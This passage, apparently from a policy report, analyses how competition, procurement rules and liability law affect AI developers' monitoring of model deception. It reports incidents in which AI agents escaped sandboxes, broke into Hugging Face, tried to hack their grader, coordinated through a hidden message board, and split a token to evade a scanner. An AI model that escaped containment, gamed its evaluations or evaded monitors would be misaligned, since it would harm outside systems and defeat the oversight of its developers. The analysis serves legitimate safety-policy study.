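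The risk of losing its reputation can deter a developer from cutting oversight if customers eventually discover the lies. Suppose a reputation for honesty is worth $1.5 billion, discovery would destroy it, and cutting oversight saves $200 million in a year. Cutting is then unprofitable if the chance of discovery that year is above about 13%. If a price war reduces the value of the reputation to $500 million, the chance must exceed 40% to make cutting unprofitable. Competition makes it easier for dissatisfied customers to leave, but it can also weaken the deterrent by reducing the profits a developer would lose.

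Insurers could reward oversight before anything goes wrong. If good monitoring reduced the annual chance of a $5 billion claim by 2 percentage points, an insurer could lower the annual premium by up to $100 million. The insurer would need reliable evidence about the monitoring, so it faces the same information problem as customers.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives a formal argument that competition can increase investment in safety. One developer sells a model to several competing deployers. An accident raises a deployer's costs and its rivals take some of its sales, so part of what a deployer gains from safety is business that would otherwise go to its rivals. With m deployers and γ measuring how easily customers can substitute one product for another, a deployer's gain from a small cost reduction exceeds the industry's gain by a factor of

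(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

When γ is 0.8, the factor is about 1.7 with two deployers and 3.7 with five. Each deployer therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

Adding deployers can still reduce safety, because each one makes fewer sales and so gains less from preventing accidents. If accident costs fall in inverse proportion to the amount of safety training data, going from two deployers to five reduces the data behind each product by about 20%, as long as the developer contributes little itself.

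The developer in Tsoy's model may also invest too little in safety, because the fees it negotiates capture only part of the benefit to deployers. This matters for honesty oversight because deployers of closed models can't read the activations themselves. A rough extension to several developers changes the fees but not safety investment, so the argument supports competition among deployers more than competition among developers. The argument also assumes that accidents always cost the deployer money, which fits a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice better than it fits an undiscovered lie.

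### How to tell which account is right

The two accounts make different predictions about what developers and customers will do.

| What to observe | If competition reduces oversight | If competition increases oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted lies a developer catches after a close rival releases a stronger model | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
| Sales after news that a model misled its users | Hardly change | Move to rivals with better test results |
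| Price of a model whose monitoring has passed an independent test | No higher than for similar models | Higher, or the model gains customers at the same price |
| Oversight at a developer that gains a large lead | Increases as the pressure eases | Stays the same or falls |

Spending on monitors is a poor measure for these comparisons, because a developer may spend less by switching to a cheaper monitor that works just as well. The share of planted lies that monitors catch is a better measure, as long as the tests stay equally difficult. A researcher would also need to rule out other causes of a decline, such as a shortage of processors or a new model that is harder to monitor.

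If developers increased oversight after a public incident, that would fit either account, since any developer might then raise its estimate of d or L. It would be much stronger evidence that competition helps if they did so before an incident, in response to a customer's test or a rival's better results.

Both accounts could be true of the same developer. It might monitor carefully for lies about failed tests, which customers will notice the next day, but hardly at all for omissions they will never discover. A study could plant both kinds of lie, measure the difference in monitoring, and check whether it shrinks when large customers start testing for omissions themselves.

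## What developers have done under competitive pressure

OpenAI stopped work on its most advanced models twice in 2026 because of safety problems, and Anthropic postponed training a new model. Since 2025, however, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have between them shortened tests, published safety reports late and weakened written commitments. Most of these cases concern security or general safety, but they are relevant to oversight of models' honesty because a developer uses many of the same monitors, staff and release schedules for both.

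### The Hugging Face incident and the first pause

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when the agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive adds that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

The agents had built a message board to work together, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not seem to know about it. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called reading agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI replied that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in the "highest risk workloads". Its monitors covered internal deployments and the main reinforcement learning runs, but not some other work that used tools. Leaving that work unmonitored saved compute, but OpenAI has not said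 that cost or competition was the reason, and it may have misjudged which work was dangerous.

On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training, then restored it with restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and put its largest planned run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller ones. Fortune describes this as the first time OpenAI has paused any development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face.

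The other cause was Astra, a model that OpenAI concluded on August 7 might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on dangerous capabilities, committed it to pausing development at that level. OpenAI restricted work on Astra even though this could help its rivals. The delay was short, and Astra went on sale on September 3, 27 days after OpenAI reached its conclusion.

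In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended internal access to its model for long-running tasks. The model had split an authentication token to get past a scanner. This earlier pause is better evidence of restraint because OpenAI reported no outside victim. The company's tests before deployment had missed the model's failures, so it used them to build new tests.

### Where the processors went

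OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that in the week after the August restrictions, the company allocated 59.2% fewer GPUs to Astra-class models and 17.2% more to other models. The increase offset about 85% of the decline.

These percentages imply that total GPU use fell by about 2%. If Astra-class work started with 100 GPUs, it lost 59.2 and other models gained about 50.3. That gain was a 17.2% increase, so the other models must have started with about 293. The total therefore fell from 393 to 384. If the GPUs that Astra-class work lost had stood idle, the total would have fallen by 15%.

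Because the GPUs went to other models, OpenAI lost much less from the restriction than it would have from a full stop. It mainly lost the difference in value between the Astra work and whatever replaced it. Restricting one class of model may therefore do little to slow a company's AI development as a whole. The monitors may also have covered less of the replacement work, because OpenAI's August monitoring rule did not apply to work that moved to models weaker than Sol. OpenAI did not say which models gained the GPUs.

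The figures cover only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, over one week. Astra's allocation had already fallen after July 20, and most of the compute it used from then until August 6 went to testing safety and security improvements. The 59.2% decline therefore doesn't measure how much capability research OpenAI gave up. In July, the shutdown caused a sharp drop in reinforcement learning and did not simply move compute elsewhere.

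### The second pause

The second pause followed the September 20 incident in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. The agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web but found a gap in OpenAI's network filters, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026) reports that users' images leaked as a result. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) adds that the system meant to shut down the run automatically also failed.

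OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. It made resumption depend on further attacks by its own testers, although closing the gap and restarting would have been faster. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what the testing agents found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

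During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI later said the pause had a competitive cost, but gave no figure.

### Anthropic's argument for continuing

Four days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic argued that it did not need one because the safeguards in its August risk report, if followed, prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

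Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's Sol. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems in other tests, but in those tests someone had given them internet access by mistake. A company could reasonably respond to that mistake by fixing the test setup and continuing to train.

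Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called for a global pause in June. This fits the two-developer model, which predicts that when competition is the obstacle, a developer would stop if everyone did, but not alone. However, the reason Anthropic gave in August was that its safeguards were good enough, and it may have believed that.

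By September, Amodei was arguing that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that in November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz writes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

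Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer delaying training without being forced to by an incident of its own, though the account comes from the company and nobody outside it can say when training would otherwise have begun.

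### Shorter tests and weaker commitments

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities, compared with months for earlier models. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

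Automation could justify a shorter testing schedule if the tests still find as much. It helps less when a tester notices something odd on the last day and has no time to investigate. Deception is especially likely to need that kind of investigation, because a tester has to compare what a model said with what it did.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies relied on their own labels for the models, which doesn't help customers who were already using them.

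OpenAI also rewrote its Preparedness Framework that April, adding a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep its safeguards more protective. It does not appear to have used the clause.

The same revision removed persuasion from the risks covered by the framework. One critic quoted by Fortune (2025) accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he welcomed the update overall. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now deal with persuasion through its usage rules or leave it to regulators. Persuasion was probably the framework's closest category to deception, but testing whether a model can change people's opinions would not show whether an agent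 lies about its work. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were already in place. It promised regular risk reports instead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for one company to keep such commitments while competitors raced ahead. Of all the cases, this is the most direct evidence that competition weakened a commitment, because the company gave competition as a reason. It doesn't show that Anthropic then spent less on oversight.

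### Pressure from staff and customers

Competition for researchers can also favour oversight. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Amodei asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies then almost always became more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible when a few hundred people have the skills every developer wants.

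OpenAI had reason to worry about losing such people. Axios reported that by August Heidecke had left, along with the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and two others who had led safety or alignment work, Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal. Axios did not give their reasons, so the departures don't show that OpenAI had cut oversight. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said that even more researchers would have left without the pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum".

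Customers seem to have applied less pressure. In September, about two months after the Hugging Face incident, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. OpenAI had evidently not lost enough customers to have spare computing capacity. Demand might have been higher without the incident, and customers may care more about being misled themselves than about a break-in at another company.

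### Proposals to slow down together

In July, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development. Press accounts differ on whether the companies or their employees signed it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it. Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

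Pachocki also gave a reason for speed that has little to do with sales. Developers, he argued, need powerful models to defend against other people's. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this argument circular because the proposed defense against the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument also weakens any agreement to slow down, because each developer can say its own next model is for defense.

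Siddiqui reports that Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with staff in September. Amodei's plan that month combined outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among developers in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. He warned that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts rivals from agreeing to hold back products.

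OpenAI made its own proposal on November 30. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and each would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going beyond a limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. Monitoring would then be a condition of further development, and a developer that fell behind on it would be delayed. But OpenAI did not specify the threshold or how to pass the check, and 凤凰网 notes that the company did not mention a role for government.

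To decide when a model has reached a limit, Pachocki had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. The average inside the brackets is the model's loss.

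Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. It is also easy to game, and a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

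Kaplan's objection matters even more for honesty. Two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in how often they lie, because later training can reward or discourage lying. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can give models more control over their written reasoning, so a limit on loss could also have this effect if it led developers to do more reinforcement learning.

Verification is another problem. OpenAI calculated its perplexity figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Evaluators inside the companies could help rivals find out sooner if one of them broke an agreement. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some such evaluators.

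Competition may have helped with disclosure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing the figures would tell competitors more about OpenAI's position. Kaplan then said he was publishing Anthropic's figures in return. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports measurements of how well the company oversees its own agents. However, a company gives up far less by publishing figures than by pausing, and it can choose which figures to publish.

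### What cheating rates would show

Outsiders can't tell how much developers spend on oversight by comparing how often their models cheat in tests. Suppose one developer's agents cheat in 1% of test runs and another's in 50%. The first developer could have trained its model better while spending little on monitors, and the second could be spending heavily on them. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test.

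A low cheating rate doesn't imply a low rate of deception, because an agent can cheat openly or lie about work it did honestly. Still, a public comparison of cheating rates would give buyers something to act on, and a developer that lost customers because of it would have a commercial reason to improve.

### Other pressures in 2026

In 2026, developers faced pressure from concern about break-ins by their models as well as from competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, so no major US developer clearly escaped this concern and could serve as a comparison. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* traces the Anthropic and Meta incidents to tests by the same outside firm, Irregular.

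*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that members of Congress were trying to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill the same week OpenAI restricted Astra. A developer might pause partly to show that it needs no new law, or to influence the law it expects. Both leading developers also faced a voluntary federal review of their models.

OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic did so in November, less than two weeks before Amodei announced the delay. A planned listing could strengthen the case for oversight, because a serious incident would lower the share price, or weaken it, because investors want fast growth. A shortage of processors also affects the decision to delay, since a developer that postpones a training run can use the compute to serve paying customers.

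Four pauses or delays at two companies are too few to separate these causes. If each had an even chance of coming just after a rival's major release, there would be a one in eight chance that either all four did or none did. The record is also uneven, because companies announce their pauses and explain them, while reports of shortened tests usually depend on an insider talking to a journalist.

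## Procurement rules that could pay for oversight

Few of OpenAI's customers buy enough to set conditions, which may be why the company lost so little business over the Hugging Face break-in. A large buyer can require honesty oversight in its contract. Governments are the easiest large buyers to study because they publish their terms and often the objections of firms that have to meet them.

### When a contract justifies the monitoring

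Suppose a buyer wants a monitoring programme with a fixed cost of F a year. The contract brings in revenue R, the developer keeps a share g of it after paying for servers, and q is the chance that the buyer would leave if the developer didn't run the programme. The programme pays for itself when

q g R > F

If F is $20 million, g is 70% and the buyer is certain to leave, the contract has to be worth about $29 million a year. If the buyer checks so seldom that the chance of losing the contract is one in four, it has to be worth $114 million a year. A buyer that always checks has as much influence as one that spends four times as much and checks a quarter of the time.

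Monitoring every customer takes a much larger contract. In the earlier example, at a 70% margin, a 20% overhead took 6% of revenue, or $600 million for a developer with $10 billion in sales. To cover that cost at the same margin, buyers who spend about $860 million a year with the developer would have to insist on monitoring.

A buyer that doesn't want to exclude anyone can score oversight in the bids. Say price counts for 60 points out of 100, and each bidder gets 60 times the lowest price divided by its own. A bidder that charges 6% more than the cheapest loses 3.4 points. If it catches 80% of the lies planted in a test and the cheapest bidder catches 30%, its lead on the test is half the test's points. The test must therefore count for about 7 points before the more careful bidder wins.

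If the buyer pays for monitoring as a separate item, developers who monitor are no longer at a price disadvantage. At 5 cents a session, monitoring ten million sessions would cost the buyer $500,000. But a developer paid for compute has a reason to use more of it, and one paid per flag has a reason to raise false alarms. Paying for the share of planted lies the developer catches, with a deduction for honest sessions it flags, comes closer to what the buyer wants.

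All of this requires audit rights and a test large enough to measure a monitor's accuracy reliably. If the test contains 200 planted lies, a monitor that catches 80% on average will usually score between 74% and 86%. With 20, it could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95%. A duty to report incidents is easier to write into a contract, but it covers only what the developer has found, so a developer can reduce what it has to report by monitoring less.

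### The American truth-seeking rule

A July 2025 executive order requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A truth-seeking model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes accuracy and objectivity, and admits uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains how agencies must apply the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal spending.

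This standard mixes honesty with accuracy. A model that repeats an error from its training data can fail it without deceiving anyone. An agent that reports only the flattering results might pass, since each statement in its report is true.

Agencies must ask every language model vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model or system card, user instructions, and a way to send feedback. None of these has to include a test for deception. Large developers usually write such documents for their other customers, so the request costs them little and gives them little reason to monitor more. The request could matter for a model released without a separate safety report, as GPT-4.1 was.

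An agency may also ask for the vendor's benchmark scores on honesty or accuracy, and for a description of any training that affects the model's factual accuracy. This is the closest the memo comes to requiring evidence about deception. The vendor runs the tests, and the agency uses the results to decide whether the model complies. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. His memo provides no separate money for any of this, so vendors have to recover the cost through their prices or absorb it.

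Under the rule, agencies should make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. This penalty raises q in the formula, provided someone notices the violation. Agencies must also give their staff a way to report bad outputs, which will work better for wrong answers that staff recognise than for lies they believe.

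The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It also exempts models agencies obtain under a free open-source licence, which agencies should check themselves. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, so it is a weak basis for a developer's long-term investment. Agencies have begun to pass the requirement on to their own purchasing staff, as the Department of Energy (2026) did in an acquisition letter in May.

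### The General Services Administration's contract terms

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the federal government use. Its clause on language models took effect on October 19, 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make its model answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty.

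That standard changed with each draft. The March version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), called for "commercial efforts" to follow the truth-seeking and neutrality principles. The June draft dropped that qualifier, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). It also required regular checks of a system's outputs against verified factual sources, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The phrase "reasonable efforts" in the final clause probably lets a developer argue that honesty training is enough without a monitor.

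The government's right to test is more promising. Agencies can run automated assessments of a model for truthfulness, bias, safety and any other factor the government chooses. An agency could measure accuracy with a set of factual questions. It could also give an AI agent a task that is bound to fail and see whether the agent reports the failure. Under the March draft, the government would have owned its benchmarks and could have kept them secret, which would have made it harder for a developer to train a model to pass. Neither test measures how well the developer's monitors work. To measure that, the agency would need to see which planted lies the monitors flagged.

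Contractors must also report, within seven days, any material change that makes outputs less truthful or weakens a model's guardrails. A developer that replaced its monitor with a worse one might have to report the change, but one that kept the monitor and ran it on half as many sessions could argue that the model itself had not changed. Contractors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

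The direct penalty is small. If the government ends an order because the contractor broke the terms, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value. On a $4 million order that is $1 million, far less than the $20 million programme in the example. A developer would worry more about losing later orders, and the government can suspend use of a model at any time.

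GSA wrote the final version after two rounds of public comment. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes objections to the June draft from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. The contractors' association PSC (2026) asked for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens. Some objections had little to do with cost. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, called the neutrality requirement technically and contractually unworkable and welcomed its near-removal.

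### Contractors who don't control the model

Many agencies buy AI from resellers or from firms that build a model into a larger system, and these contractors see little of what the model's developer does. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) object that contractors cannot force a developer to disclose how a model reached its answer or to change its standard terms. The coalition, whose members sell to the government, asked GSA to excuse a contractor whenever a developer's refusal to cooperate caused the contractor to violate the clause.

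That would be fair to the reseller, but it could leave nobody responsible for the monitoring. Suppose a reseller earns $300,000 from a $10 million contract and the developer gets the rest. The reseller can't afford a $20 million monitoring programme. The developer could, but it hasn't promised the government anything. An oversight requirement will change the developer's spending only if it is in the developer's contract.

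The final clause partly does this. The contractor stays responsible, must make its best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors, and must pass the terms on to those that handle government data while designing, developing or running the model. A developer that serves the model from its own computers would normally be one of these subcontractors. If it refuses the terms, the reseller must find another model or give up the sale.

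### European and British terms

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, updated in March 2025, are voluntary terms that public bodies can add to a purchase contract. The version for high-risk systems follows the EU's AI Act. It sets requirements for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, and gives the buyer audit rights. The clauses leave payment and liability to the rest of the contract.

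British guidance is less demanding. Procurement Policy Note 017 (2025) is mainly about suppliers' use of AI to write bids, and includes optional questions that buyers can use to require disclosure. The government's *AI Playbook* (2025) warns officials that language models can produce false statements and tells them to keep meaningful human control. Neither document requires a test for deception, though a department could add one to its own contract.

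| Rule | Evidence about deception or accuracy | Who verifies it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo | Accuracy in general terms; honesty scores only if the agency asks | The agency, mostly from the vendor's documents | The vendor, unless its price covers the cost |
| GSA clause | Efforts on factual accuracy; notice if outputs become less truthful | The agency, which may run its own tests | The contractor for compliance and presumably the agency for its tests |
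| EU model clauses, high-risk version | Accuracy | The supplier first, then the buyer through an audit | Whoever the contract names |
| UK guidance | Neither | The buyer, if it chooses to ask | Not specified |

### Buyers who push the other way

Government buyers also press for low prices. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that agencies get 40% off the token price of Claude models, with no minimum purchase. *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (Robles, 2026) reports that similar deals with technology companies had saved more than $1.6 billion by August.

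A discount makes a monitoring programme harder to justify. At a 70% margin, usage with a list price of $100 costs $30 to serve. With 40% off, the developer's profit on that usage falls from $70 to $30. Covering the $20 million programme from profit then takes about $67 million of usage at list prices, up from $29 million. The discount might bring in enough extra business to make up for this, but the developer can't count on that without a minimum purchase. Nothing suggests that Anthropic cut its oversight to offer the lower price.

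Buyers can also restrict monitoring to protect their data. GSA's March draft required "eyes off" handling, which let staff read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. It also banned using that data to improve any model. A probe could still have flagged a suspicious session, but the developer might not have been able to let a person read it or use a confirmed lie as a training example. The final clause gives security and support providers access only as far as the contract requires, so an agency that wants human review of suspected deception should name it as part of the service.

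The same draft would have barred a model from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft followed the government's public break with Anthropic. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

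On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

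The dispute was about permitted uses, not honesty. But a developer needs much the same control to oversee a model, because it has to read sessions, retrain the model when it lies, and sometimes stop it. If a buyer treats that control as a danger, a developer that wants the contract has a reason to hand over the model and stop overseeing it. The buyer would then have to supply the monitors and reviewers itself.

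Private buyers respond to price as well. On November 20, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and effective. The chairs called this a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

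The low price of an open-weight model does not include honesty oversight, which the user has to provide. Banning models by country of origin would remove some of the cheapest competitors and could ease the pressure on American developers' prices, but it would not require those developers to catch any more lies.

### What cybersecurity certification costs suppliers

American defence contractors already work under a rule that makes oversight a condition of sale. The Defense Department had long required them to protect sensitive information, but mostly took their word that they did. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme added outside assessments for many contracts, and contractors pay for these assessments.

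In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that an outside assessment at the middle level, with the annual confirmations that follow, would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. The department left out the cost of implementing the 110 security requirements, on the grounds that contractors already had to meet them.

| Annual defence revenue | Estimated cost over three years | Share of defence revenue |
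|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $105,000 | 3.5% |
| $10 million | $105,000 | 0.35% |
| $100 million | $118,000 | 0.04% |

A certificate for honesty oversight would burden small suppliers in the same way. A firm that adapts an open-weight model for a few agencies would have to pay for an outside test on top of its own probe and labels. If the burden drives small firms out, agencies will depend more on the few large developers and have less power to make demands of them.

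The comparison with cybersecurity is weaker on what an assessor would check. A cybersecurity assessor can confirm that a company encrypts its files or limits who can log in. Confirming that a developer runs a monitor would not show how many lies the monitor misses, so to certify it, an assessor would have to plant known lies and count how many it catches. The assessor would also have to repeat the test whenever the developer released a new model, which happens far more often than every three years.

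Agencies could lower the cost by sharing results. If 20 agencies each ran a $50,000 test on the same model, they would spend $1 million in total. If GSA ran one test for all of them with 1,000 planted lies, it might cost several times $50,000 but would still be cheaper. A small supplier would also have to go through the test only once for each release. Agencies with unusual tasks would have to add their own cases.

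## Liability, disclosure duties and insurance

Purchasing conditions protect only buyers. Other people harmed by an agent usually have no contract with its developer, so they must rely on liability law, which determines when one party has to pay for another's loss. The prospect of paying can also lead a developer to spend more on oversight, and how much more depends on the liability rule that courts apply.

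### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand proposed a test for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. By his rule, a precaution is due when

B < P L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, L is the loss, and P is how much the precaution reduces the chance of that loss.

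Monitoring that adds a 20% overhead to $1 billion of inference costs $200 million. If it cuts the yearly chance of a $20 billion loss from 2% to 0.8%, the expected loss falls from $400 million to $160 million. This saves $240 million, more than the monitoring costs, so a developer that skips the monitoring is negligent. A further monitor that cost $100 million and cut the chance from 0.8% to 0.5% would save only $60 million, so the developer would not have to buy it.

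Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. A developer that can pay in full would make the same two choices under this rule as under negligence. Under negligence, victims bear the remaining $160 million of expected loss, because a careful developer owes them nothing. Strict liability shifts that loss to the developer, which then has a reason to charge more for risky uses or offer fewer of them.

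Negligence is harder for a court to apply than strict liability because it requires estimates of the probability of harm and the size of the loss, which nobody has published for AI deception. Strict liability avoids that calculation, but it makes developers pay for incidents that no affordable monitor would have stopped.

A developer might not be able to defend itself by showing that its rivals monitor no more than it does. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time.

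### Firms that cannot pay in full

"The Judgment Proof Problem", a 1986 paper by the economist Steven Shavell, explains why liability gives a firm too little incentive to prevent harm it can't fully pay for. A developer with $5 billion can lose at most $5 billion, even if its victims lose $20 billion. If monitoring lowers the chance of that loss by 1.2 percentage points, it saves the developer an expected $60 million under strict liability (1.2% of $5 billion), so the developer won't spend $200 million on it.

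Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, because a firm that takes due care is not liable. In the example, due care eliminates the firm's 2% chance of losing its assets instead of only reducing it to 0.8%.

| Developer's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does it buy the $200 million of monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $60 million | $100 million | Under neither rule |
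| $12 billion | $144 million | $240 million | Only under negligence |
| $20 billion | $240 million | $400 million | Under both |

This advantage of negligence depends on how courts treat causation. A careless developer can argue that the monitor would have missed the incident anyway, which is true of 40% of the losses in the example. If courts could identify those losses and excuse the developer from them, monitoring would save the developer no more under negligence than under strict liability. But in most civil cases, a claimant only has to show that proper care would probably have prevented the loss, and every claimant can meet that standard if the monitor prevents 60% of losses.

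If a monitor is less accurate, there might be no customer who could show that it would probably have caught the lie that harmed them. The probe in *AgentDecept* had a 19% detection rate at its strictest setting, which is too low to show this, and a 57% rate at the next setting, which might be enough. Negligence law may therefore give developers little reason to run a monitor that catches fewer than half of lies, even if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost.

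The largest developers could probably pay $20 billion. Smaller developers could not, and neither could most deployers.

### Punitive damages for harm that goes untraced

A developer also pays only for harm that somebody traces to it. If victims trace half of the losses in the example, monitoring saves a wealthy developer $120 million under strict liability, which no longer covers its cost. The developer would buy monitoring only if victims traced more than 83% of losses.

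Courts could correct for this by raising the award in the cases that reach them. In a 1998 article on punitive damages, Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky recommended multiplying the loss by 1/p, where p is the chance that the injurer has to pay. If p is one half, double damages restore the full incentive.

The multiplier is very large for lies that victims rarely discover. If one victim in 50 finds out, a $10,000 loss requires a $500,000 award, of which $490,000 is punitive. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Increasing the award also has no effect on a developer that could not have paid the original amount.

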